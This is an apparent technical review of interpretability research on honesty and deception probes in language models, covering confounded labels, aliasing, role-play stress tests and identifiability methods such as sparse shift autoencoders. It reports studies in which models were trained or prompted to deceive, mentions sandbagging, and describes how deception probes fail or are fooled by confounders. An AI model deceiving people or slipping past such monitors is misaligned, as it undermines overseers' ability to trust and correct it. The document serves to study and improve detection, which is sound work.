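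Makelov and colleagues themselves noted that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the small network. Rotating the hidden coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries x, without changing what the network computes. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The distinction therefore assumes that these components are meaningful units, which can't be established from behaviour alone.

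The two teams largely agree on the measurements. In their own experiments with GPT-2, Wu and colleagues changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases with a residual-stream direction and in 4% with an MLP direction. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply by Wu and colleagues, is also a co-author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

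Later work has shifted from describing an "illusion" to studying when unnatural activations matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats a departure from normal activations as harmless to many claims if it lies in the null space of the model's behaviour. For instance, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing its size makes no difference. A departure can be harmful if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that don't appear in the test.

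Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting pathways in pretrained language models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task about gender, when DAS was trained with an easily detected kind of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through planted pathways. DAS still succeeded when Liu kept it from using the subspace that the model actually uses. The experiment shows that a search for effective directions will exploit such pathways, but it doesn't establish how common they are in ordinary models, because Liu planted them. Liu's detector, which looks for individual units behaving outside their normal range, separated successes through planted pathways from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, but it works only for pathways that push units outside that range.

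A similar problem affects the search for circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the model and checking whether the output stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods proposed for tasks in pretrained models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs compared, the circuit with the better score on the usual test reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of this kind, the ranking reversed in 96.

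## Labels that cannot tell honesty from its correlates

Many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so researchers usually rely on labelled examples to pick one. In the original honesty data, the labels could not separate honesty from hedging because the two always occurred together. Most traits occur together only some of the time, so their labels contain some information that distinguishes them. How much of that information the direction reflects depends on the method, the noise, and whether anyone labelled the other trait.

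### How far a correlated trait tilts the direction

In the earlier formula h = z·a + s·b + noise, z is +1 for honest answers and s is +1 for hedged ones. Suppose a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, honest answers and hedged answers each make up half the total, and r is the correlation between the two traits. At r = 0.8, nine in ten honest answers and one in ten dishonest answers are hedged.

The average of s among honest answers is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In general it is r, and among dishonest answers it is −r. The noise averages out, so honest answers have the mean a + r·b and dishonest ones −a − r·b. The difference in means is

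2(a + r·b)

The tangent of its angle to a is the correlation r. The angle is about 39 degrees at r = 0.8 and still about 17 degrees at r = 0.3.

A fitted linear probe does better because it allows for how much the activations vary within each group. To get the probe that predicts z with the smallest squared error, divide each coordinate of the difference in means by its variance within the groups. Along a, only the noise varies, with variance σ². Along b, hedging varies too, which gives 1 − r² + σ². The probe therefore points along

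a/σ² + r·b/(1 − r² + σ²)

and the tangent of its angle to a is rσ²/(1 − r² + σ²). For r = 0.8 and σ² = 0.25 this is 0.2/0.61, or about 18 degrees. The probe leans towards tone because noise makes honesty hard to read along a alone, and tone is useful extra evidence for as long as the correlation lasts. With less noise it leans less. As r approaches 1, however, the angle approaches 45 degrees whatever the noise, and the probe becomes the mixture a + b.

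The table gives the AUROC of four directions at r = 0.8, assuming Gaussian noise with variance 0.25.

| Direction | Angle to a | AUROC on all answers | AUROC on honest blunt against dishonest hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, a | 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Best linear probe | 18° | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Difference in means | 39° | 0.994 | 0.671 |
| Hedging, b | 90° | 0.898 | 0.002 |

On new answers with the same mix of traits, the first three directions perform almost equally well, and the tilted probe does slightly better than the true honesty direction. The directions differ on the one answer in ten where honesty and tone don't match.

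*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on correlates of the concept it is trained to detect, even when they don't improve its accuracy. The proof covers max-margin classifiers, which keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, converges to such a classifier if a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly and training continues long enough without a penalty on large weights.

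For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation is honesty and the second is tone. Honest answers have the activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and dishonest answers have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), all equally often. The first coordinate alone separates the answers perfectly, and tone has no correlation with the honesty label over the whole dataset. But in the two kinds of answer nearest the boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), tone and honesty have the same sign. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1, while one that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41. The max-margin probe is therefore the equal mixture, 45 degrees from honesty. The difference in means is (4, 0), which points exactly along honesty. In this example, balancing tone across the labels is enough for the difference in means to recover the honesty direction, but not for the max-margin probe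 to do so.

### Adding a label for the other trait

If researchers label hedging as well, they can turn the regression round and predict the activations from the two labels. The covariance of h with z is a + r·b, and its covariance with s is r·a + b. Solving for a gives

a = (cov(h, z) − r·cov(h, s)) / (1 − r²)

and swapping z and s gives b. This works for every r below 1. At r = 1 both covariances equal a + b and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so no method can separate the traits without further assumptions. Just below 1 the traits are separable but expensive to separate, because the sampling variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r²). That factor is 2.8 at r = 0.8 and 50 at r = 0.99. The alternative is to collect equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, which makes r zero and the plain difference in means 2a. Either way, somebody has to know that hedging is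 the trait to measure or balance.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied this approach to two traits that usually agree: whether an answer is correct, and whether the model judges it correct when asked afterwards. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times each. Lu kept the questions that received both correct and incorrect answers, asked the model whether it believed each answer, and kept only the confident replies. The resulting data included all four combinations, including correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

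Lu first took the plain difference in means between correct and incorrect answers on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons (four models, with transfer both ways between the subjects), this direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874. The direction followed the model's own judgement, though a researcher would have called it a correctness direction.

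Lu then used both labels to compute a separate direction for each trait. The self-judgement direction transferred to the other subject, ranking the conflicting answers by self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction did not transfer, with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441 for ranking the same answers by correctness. Even within a single subject, its AUROC was below chance in seven of eight cases.

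This doesn't contradict the formula, which recovers the direction in which a trait moves the activation. If a and b are not perpendicular, an activation's score along a also depends on b. Suppose correctness is a = (1, 0) and self-judgement is b = (2, 1). A correct but rejected answer has the activation a − b = (−1, −1), and a wrong but endorsed one has (1, 1), so the wrong answer scores higher along the true correctness direction. The probe (1, −2), which is perpendicular to b, gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong one −1. Something like this may explain Lu's result. Lu tested only directions built from averages, and didn't test whether another probe could read correctness better. Lu also selected questions on which the models were inconsistent and judgements they were confident in, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

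### Perfect aliasing in a game of allies and rivals

Researchers often fit a truth probe in situations where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, then use it to catch lies elsewhere. In the situations used for fitting, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give have a correlation of exactly 1. Dylan Jayabahu studied this procedure in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

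On every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Jayabahu calls it *perfect aliasing* when two candidate labels agree on all the fitting data. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on ally trials are therefore identical, because they use the same activations and the same labels.

On rival trials, the labels for truth and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one. Its AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores above a random trial with bit 0, counting ties as half. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a trial with bit 0 scores above one with bit 1, because the rival trials with bit 1 are exactly those with the prescribed answer 0. This holds for any scores. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on these trials has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

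In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for deceiving rivals, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. Probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the last layer over three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the true bit, though someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that training had taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it.

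The labels don't determine whether an ally-fitted probe will track the truth or the prescribed answer. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In the models where the probe inverted at the last layer, it often read the truth perfectly at earlier ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Middle layers may therefore favour truth over the prescribed answer, but researchers have observed this in particular models, and the fitting labels don't guarantee it.

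Jayabahu acknowledges that the mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so a probe might just read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the number of items in two queues. The mixed probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 of a Gemma model and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model reliably deceived rivals in the harder version, so the main result rests on the easier one.

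Aliasing can also be partial. Many deception probes use the instruction as the label: "dishonest" means that the prompt asked for a lie, whether or not the model told one. Suppose a researcher gives both instructions equally often, and let d₁ and d₂ be the rates at which the model lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction. The instruction label then agrees with actual lying at the rate

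γ = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and the labels were perfectly aliased. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its γ was 0.785. Researchers can calculate γ without a probe or activations, and use it to work out how much data they need. At γ = 0.95, they need about 500 trials to get 25 in which the two labels disagree.

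### Refitted and frozen probes

Perfect aliasing also complicates comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu used 15 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on the ally trials of a single wording and used it unchanged on the other 14, and for comparison refitted a probe on the ally trials of each wording.

On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both probes read the same activations, so the gap comes entirely from the probes, and no check on ally trials could have shown which one to trust.

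Freezing a probe does not always solve the problem. When Jayabahu took probes fitted on the game with a stated bit and applied them to the version with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although newly fitted probes reached 1.000. The fitting data also matter in less artificial settings. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, compared about 2,000 deception probes on a fixed set of test data and found that the pair of system prompts used for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance.

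### Role-play that sets truth against other traits

The ally-and-rival game has one-letter answers and a single secret. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same ambiguity in full sentences. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, giving 8,916 responses. They answered first as an ordinary assistant and then in the role of someone who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. The system prompt named the role but didn't say how to answer. The team counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

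They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On the original data, a probe could succeed just by recognising the system prompt, since every lie followed a role-play prompt and no true answer did. They therefore added a "shared-persona" test, in which both the lie and the true answer follow the role-play prompt.

In the shared-persona test, however, the true answer is also the one that breaks character, and the one the model would be less likely to write in that role. To find out which of these traits the probes follow, the team built three smaller datasets, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

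- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, the model assigns the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply need not agree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

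The table gives AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was fitted on | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, as in Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
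| Similar instructions, with a classifier for each token | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" with yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
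| "Are you being deceptive?" with yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well on the original prompts, but several dropped sharply in the shared-persona test. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe reached 0.991 when the team put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so the use of pasted-in answers the model wouldn't have given does not fully explain the drop.

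Compliance gave the worst results. Eight of the nine earlier probe versions ranked false answers in the right brackets above true answers in the wrong ones. The exception was the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, which was inverted on the original prompts. A score near zero shows that a probe tracks something negatively correlated with truth in that dataset, though not necessarily compliance itself. It could be partly tracking likelihood, since "(13)" is probably also an unlikely reply to a request for square brackets. But likelihood can't be the whole explanation for the chat-format probe, because that probe scored 1.000 when the false answers were the likely ones.

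### A probe fitted on conflicting instructions

Von Klinski and colleagues built their new probe by supplementing the chat-format statements with examples whose system prompt requires the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt might say to always answer "No" before the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both possible answers and labelled each according to the facts, so "Yes" counted as honest although it disobeyed the instruction.

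With these examples, the score for compliance rose from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score in the shared-persona test rose from 0.885 to 0.976. The new probe was also trained on an extra topic, chemical symbols, but leaving it out made almost no difference. The perfect confounder scores were expected, since the team designed the training data with those confounders in mind. The shared-persona result is better evidence, because none of the training examples involve personas.

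The extra examples make up about a third of the training data. In the rest, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement is also the compliant one. If that request counts as an instruction, truth and compliance still have a correlation of about 1/3. With a noise variance of 0.25, the formula above implies that the best linear probe would lean only about 4 degrees towards compliance. A researcher who knows the confounder can therefore remove most of its influence without perfectly balanced data.

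Other results suggest that the list of three confounders is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder datasets and 1.000 on the original prompts, but only 0.171 in the shared-persona test. The probe must have responded to something else that varies with truth in that test, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe's AUROC in the shared-persona test was 0.900 on average but only 0.693 for a wizard from the world of *Harry Potter*. The team suggests that models may mix facts about fictional worlds with facts about the real one when the training text describes those worlds at length.

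### Sarcasm, recitals and what counts as a lie

The role-play tests check whether probes miss falsehoods. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested for the opposite error, false alarms on harmless text. They used two existing deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one fitted on honest and deceptive instructions and the other on stories in which a character has a reason to lie. Their test prompts have the model make sarcastic remarks, play a game called "Wrong Answers Only", recite an excuse as an actor in rehearsal, translate or paraphrase a deceptive line, or speak as a visiting alien or a medieval peasant. They labelled every response honest because the model wasn't trying to mislead the user.

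The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses as deceptive on sarcasm, wrong answers and recitals, but under 36% on the alien, paraphrase and translation prompts. The probe fitted on stories flagged 96% of the medieval peasant responses, while the one fitted on instructions flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes react to falsehood, role-play or the subject of deception rather than to an intention to deceive, but they don't extend this conclusion to other probes or models.

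The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a probe that flags only falsehoods would not flag it either. The model adds harmless comments to the paraphrases and translations, and because the team averaged the scores over the whole response, these comments may have lowered the averages.

There is also a conflict between the two sets of tests. When a model playing a medieval physician states a falsehood, von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie. When a model playing a medieval peasant does the same, Gupta and colleagues label it honest. A probe that flagged every false statement would do well on the role-play dataset and badly on the peasant, and a probe for the intention to deceive would do the reverse. Both labels are defensible: one serves to protect users from false content, the other to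 catch a model that schemes. But no single ranking of the same sentences can satisfy both, and a researcher who calls either one "the honesty direction" has chosen a definition as well as a dataset. (Whether lies of different kinds share a direction at all is a further question.)

For strategic deception, the labels may not be available. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. They think the workarounds proposed so far are useful but not sufficient on their own.

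### Does decorrelated training data solve the problem?

There is good evidence for the objection that the probes failed because of poor training data and that better data will fix them. Two repairs worked without a new kind of probe. Adding one type of question fixed the probe of von Klinski and colleagues. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean data collapse when the data change, but Jayabahu notes that training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection.

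But in each case the researchers first had to guess the confounder. Correcting for a known confounder can also increase the weight of an unknown one. Suppose the activation contains a third term t·d, where t is an unlabelled trait that correlates at 0.2 with honesty and is uncorrelated with hedging. At r = 0.8, the plain difference in means is 2(a + 0.8b + 0.2d). Adjusting for hedging changes this to 2(a + 0.56d), because the adjustment divides the correlation of 0.2 by 1 − r². The angle from the honesty direction falls from 40 degrees to 29, but the weight of the hidden trait nearly triples.

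Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, present a method for medical image networks that comes close to warning when a confounder is missing from the list of concepts. They analyse all the listed concepts together and report how much of the variation in a layer each one explains given the others, and how much they leave unexplained. In one test they checked a skin-cancer network for a microscope artefact that had never appeared in its training images. As they strengthened the artefact's correlation with melanoma in the test images, its score from an ordinary linear probe rose to 12% of the total for all concepts, while its score from their method stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

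A large unexplained share of the variation in activations can mean that a concept is missing from the list, but in a language model the share would be large anyway, because most of the variation has nothing to do with honesty. If the missing concept always accompanied honesty in the data, the method would attribute its variation to honesty and leave none of it unexplained.

Other approaches look for directions that carry over to new situations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* finds that the directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data. Its method splits the activations into principal components and has a language model guess, from the texts that score highest and lowest on each component, whether that component is a general sign of deception. Probes restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of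 the gap to the best possible selection on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method for learning from ambiguous labels. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting, then uses a few labels from that setting to choose between them. Researchers don't have to identify the confounder in advance. In the ally-and-rival game, the method could produce one probe for truth and one for the prescribed answer, and a few labelled rival trials would show which is which. It works only if the unlabelled data include cases where the classifiers disagree and someone can label a few of them correctly. Researchers may have neither such cases nor correct labels for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

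## Contrastive pairs and the changes they must contain

When labels can't separate two traits, pairs of texts offer another kind of information. Knowing that some factors stayed the same between two texts, even without knowing which ones, can rule out explanations that would fit each text on its own. How much it rules out depends on which traits change together across the pairs.

### Pairs that share some factors

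When the mixing function can be anything, infinitely many sets of factors fit the same unlabelled single observations. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that pairs of observations can remove this ambiguity. Their model draws independent, continuous factors for the first item of a pair. The second keeps some of these values and gets new random values for the other k factors. Both then pass through the same smooth, invertible mixing function. The researcher has to know how many factors changed, but not which ones.

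If exactly one factor changes in every contrastive pair, a researcher can reject the rival factors from the impossibility proof. In that proof's example, two texts had the same hedging value, 6, but honesty values of 9 and 5. Both rival factors changed between these texts, the first from 8.6 to 5.7 and the second from 2.3 to 5.7.

For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that two randomly chosen pairs both keep fixed. Suppose honesty, tone and topic vary, and each pair changes one of them. A pair that changes tone keeps honesty and topic, and a pair that changes topic keeps honesty and tone, so honesty is the only factor that both keep. If honesty and tone always changed together, every pair that kept honesty would also keep tone, and no comparison could isolate either. When the conditions hold, the data determine each factor separately, up to the order of the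 factors and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each.

In practice, k is unknown and varies, so Locatello and colleagues' algorithms estimate it from each pair. They measure how much each coordinate differs between the two items, set a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest difference, and treat coordinates that differ by less than that as shared. Across five image datasets and more than 15,000 trained networks, unlabelled pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably.

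### Content isolated as a block

Honest answers may hedge more often than dishonest ones, which would violate the independence assumption. The theorems in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) allow such dependence but recover less. They divide the factors into content, which stays exactly the same within every pair, and style, which may change. Content may influence style. Each style variable must have some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own. The mixing must be smooth and invertible, and almost every combination of factor values must be possible, which excludes cases where honesty fully determines tone.

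If the researcher also knows the number of content variables, an encoder g recovers the content by minimising

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are the two items of a pair. The first term makes g give both items the same output, so the output can't depend on style. H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. Without it, g could send every item to the same point.

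The theorem recovers content only as a block. If honesty and topic stay fixed in every pair while tone changes, the encoder returns two numbers that can mix honesty and topic in any invertible way. Isolating honesty would require pairs that keep honesty fixed and change everything else, including the topic. Contrastive pairs for steering change honesty and try to keep everything else fixed, so honesty becomes the style and the theorem recovers the other factors but not honesty.

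Even a perfectly isolated block can predict other traits. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the learned block predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. It predicted style with an R² of 0.07 when the variables were independent, but 0.80 when content influenced style. A representation that captures only honesty could likewise predict hedging if honest answers tend to be hedged.

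The experiments on images show how hard it is to change only what one intends. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used pictures of seven kinds of object. When they changed the positions in the scene and rendered it again, a classifier could still identify the object perfectly from the learned content. When they cropped the pictures instead, a common way of varying position, accuracy fell to 0.14 for small crops, no better than guessing. Adding colour distortion to the crops restored it to 1.00. Rewording a text or adding an instruction gives less control than rendering a scene.

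### Datasets selected for a concept

Researchers often have whole collections instead of matched pairs, for example a set of answers chosen for their honesty. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove when such collections determine the concepts behind them. They start from a base dataset with an almost arbitrary distribution and add datasets that each favour certain values of one or more concepts. Let u be a text's hidden representation, w the vector of one concept and v the value that a dataset favours. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the selection,

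log( p_selected(u) / p_base(u) ) = −(v − w·u)² / (2σ²) + constant

The right-hand side depends on u only through w·u, the value of the concept. A perfect classifier that separates the selected texts from the base texts must therefore use only that concept, even if the concept correlates with others in the base dataset. The difference in means between the two datasets would still pick up the correlated concepts.

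The concept vectors have to be linearly independent, and the datasets need enough different combinations of concepts and favoured values. For any two concepts, some dataset must select on the first but not the second. About n + 2 datasets, including the base, are then enough to recover the values of n concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift. For five concepts, about seven datasets are enough even if the hidden representation has 1,000 dimensions, whereas earlier results typically required about as many datasets as dimensions. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each dataset selects on.

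The condition is easy to violate by accident. An annotator who picks answers that sound candid selects on tone as well as honesty. If every honesty dataset comes from such annotators, no dataset selects on honesty without tone.

Rajendran and colleagues also use their framework to explain a steering method that averages the activation differences between true and false answers to the same questions. They argue that if the pairs are diverse, changes in other concepts cancel out and leave only the truth direction. This is correct only if those changes average to zero. If true answers hedge more than false ones, the average will also include a change in tone. On TruthfulQA, steering with the averaged vector raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7% to 28.8%, while a random direction gave 25.8%. So the vector has some relation to truth, but we can't tell from this test what else it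 contains.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply the idea of partly shared factors to language models. Their method needs no labels, and its pairs may differ in several unknown concepts at once. Let c be the list of a text's concept values and A the matrix whose columns are the concept directions, so that h = Ac. The difference between the activations of two texts is then

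h′ − h = A(c′ − c)

A model may represent more concepts than its activations have coordinates, so nobody could recover all of c from h. But any concept with the same value in both texts of a pair cancels when we subtract one text's activations from the other's. The differences therefore involve only the set V of concepts that change in at least some pairs, and V may be small.

The encoder turns each difference into |V| numbers, one estimated change per concept. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the difference. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt difference while keeping the average number of nonzero estimates below a limit β. The identifiability results rest on four assumptions:

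1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V can't contain more concepts than an activation has coordinates.
3. The changes in the data span all |V| dimensions.
4. For any two concepts in V, some pairs change the first but not the second. In addition, among pairs that change the same set of concepts, the sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution.

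Proposition 1 shows that the first three assumptions are enough for the autoencoder to recover the changes up to an invertible linear map, even without the limit on nonzero estimates. Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts. Every solution then recovers the individual concepts up to order and scale, and each decoder direction is a steering vector for one concept.

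Proposition 1 alone is too weak for steering. Suppose a is the honesty direction, b is the tone direction, and the decoder has learned 2a + b and a − b. These rebuild every difference perfectly, but adding either one to an activation changes both honesty and tone. Their sum, 3a, changes only honesty, but to find that combination a researcher would need pairs known to differ in a single concept, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

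The proof of Proposition 2 is a counting argument. The true directions rebuild every difference exactly and stay within the limit, so any other solution must do both. By Proposition 1, its outputs are linear mixtures of the true changes. An output that mixes honesty and tone is nonzero whenever either of them changes, because two continuously varying changes cancel exactly with probability zero. Since the map is invertible, one can match each output to a different concept that it contains. Each output is then nonzero at least as often as its concept changes, and the limit on the average means it can't be nonzero more often. Some pairs change tone but not honesty. If the output matched to honesty also contained tone, it would be nonzero in those pairs too, and the average would exceed the limit, so each output can contain only one concept.

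### Which pairs determine the honesty direction

Let Δz be the change in honesty and Δs the change in tone within a pair, and suppose both vary continuously in size. The activation difference is Δz·a + Δs·b, but for any number λ it also equals

Δz·(a + λb) + (Δs − λΔz)·b

This second form treats a + λb as the honesty direction. The table counts the nonzero coefficients in each form when λ isn't zero.

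| What the pair changes | Coefficients with a and b | Coefficients with a + λb and b |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and tone | 2 | 2 |
| Tone only | 1 | 1 |
| Honesty only | 1 | 2 |

If the data contain only pairs that change both traits and pairs that change tone alone, every value of λ gives an equally sparse description, so the data can't determine how much tone is mixed into the honesty direction. Adding pairs that change honesty alone determines the direction, even if the pairs are unlabelled, because only λ = 0 describes each of them with one coefficient.

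In the same equation, the coefficient of the supposed honesty direction is Δz whatever λ is. Pairs that change either both traits or tone alone therefore determine how to measure a change in honesty, but not which vector to add for steering. Pairs that change either both traits or honesty alone determine the steering vector a, but the measured change in honesty may include some of the change in tone.

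Continuous changes matter as well. In the earlier examples, both traits were always +1 or −1, so every change was 0, 2 or −2. Joshi and colleagues list distributions with finitely many values among those that fail their fourth assumption. Suppose that honesty and tone have a correlation of 0.8, each is present in half the answers, and a researcher pairs answers at random. Then 41% of the pairs change both traits, 9% change only honesty and 9% change only tone. When both change, they nearly always change in the same direction, so with λ = 1 the coefficient on b is zero. Although all three kinds of pair occur, the mixture is sparser, because a + b and b need only about 0.69 nonzero coefficients per pair on average, while the true directions need 1.00.

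In practice, the autoencoder limits the average absolute size of the coefficients instead of their number, because training can't optimise a count directly. This doesn't help identify the true directions here. If a and b are perpendicular and all decoder directions have length 1, the absolute values add up to 1.79 per pair for the mixture, which is less than the 2.00 for the true directions.

### Recovery scores on two language models

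Joshi and colleagues tested the method on last-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They compared it with public sparse autoencoders trained on large datasets (GemmaScope, for Gemma) and with linear probes trained on labelled data. The table gives mean correlation coefficients (MCC), computed here between learned features and concept labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift, Gemma | GemmaScope | Labelled probe, Gemma | Sparse shift, Pythia | Public autoencoder, Pythia |
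|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gender of a word | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| "Correlated" concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
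| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The most striking result is 0.90 against 0.58 on the correlated concepts, but it doesn't carry over to Pythia, where the public autoencoder came within about 0.01. The dataset is also easier than its name suggests. It pairs English job titles with their French or German equivalents. The two concepts, the change to French and the change to German, are related in meaning, but each pair contains only one of them, which settles the ambiguity. An honesty dataset in which tone nearly always changes too would be a much harder test.

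The dataset with gender and language is closer to the worked example. It contains equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, or both. The sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.05 higher than GemmaScope on this dataset, the same lead it had on the two datasets where only one concept varies and there is nothing to disentangle.

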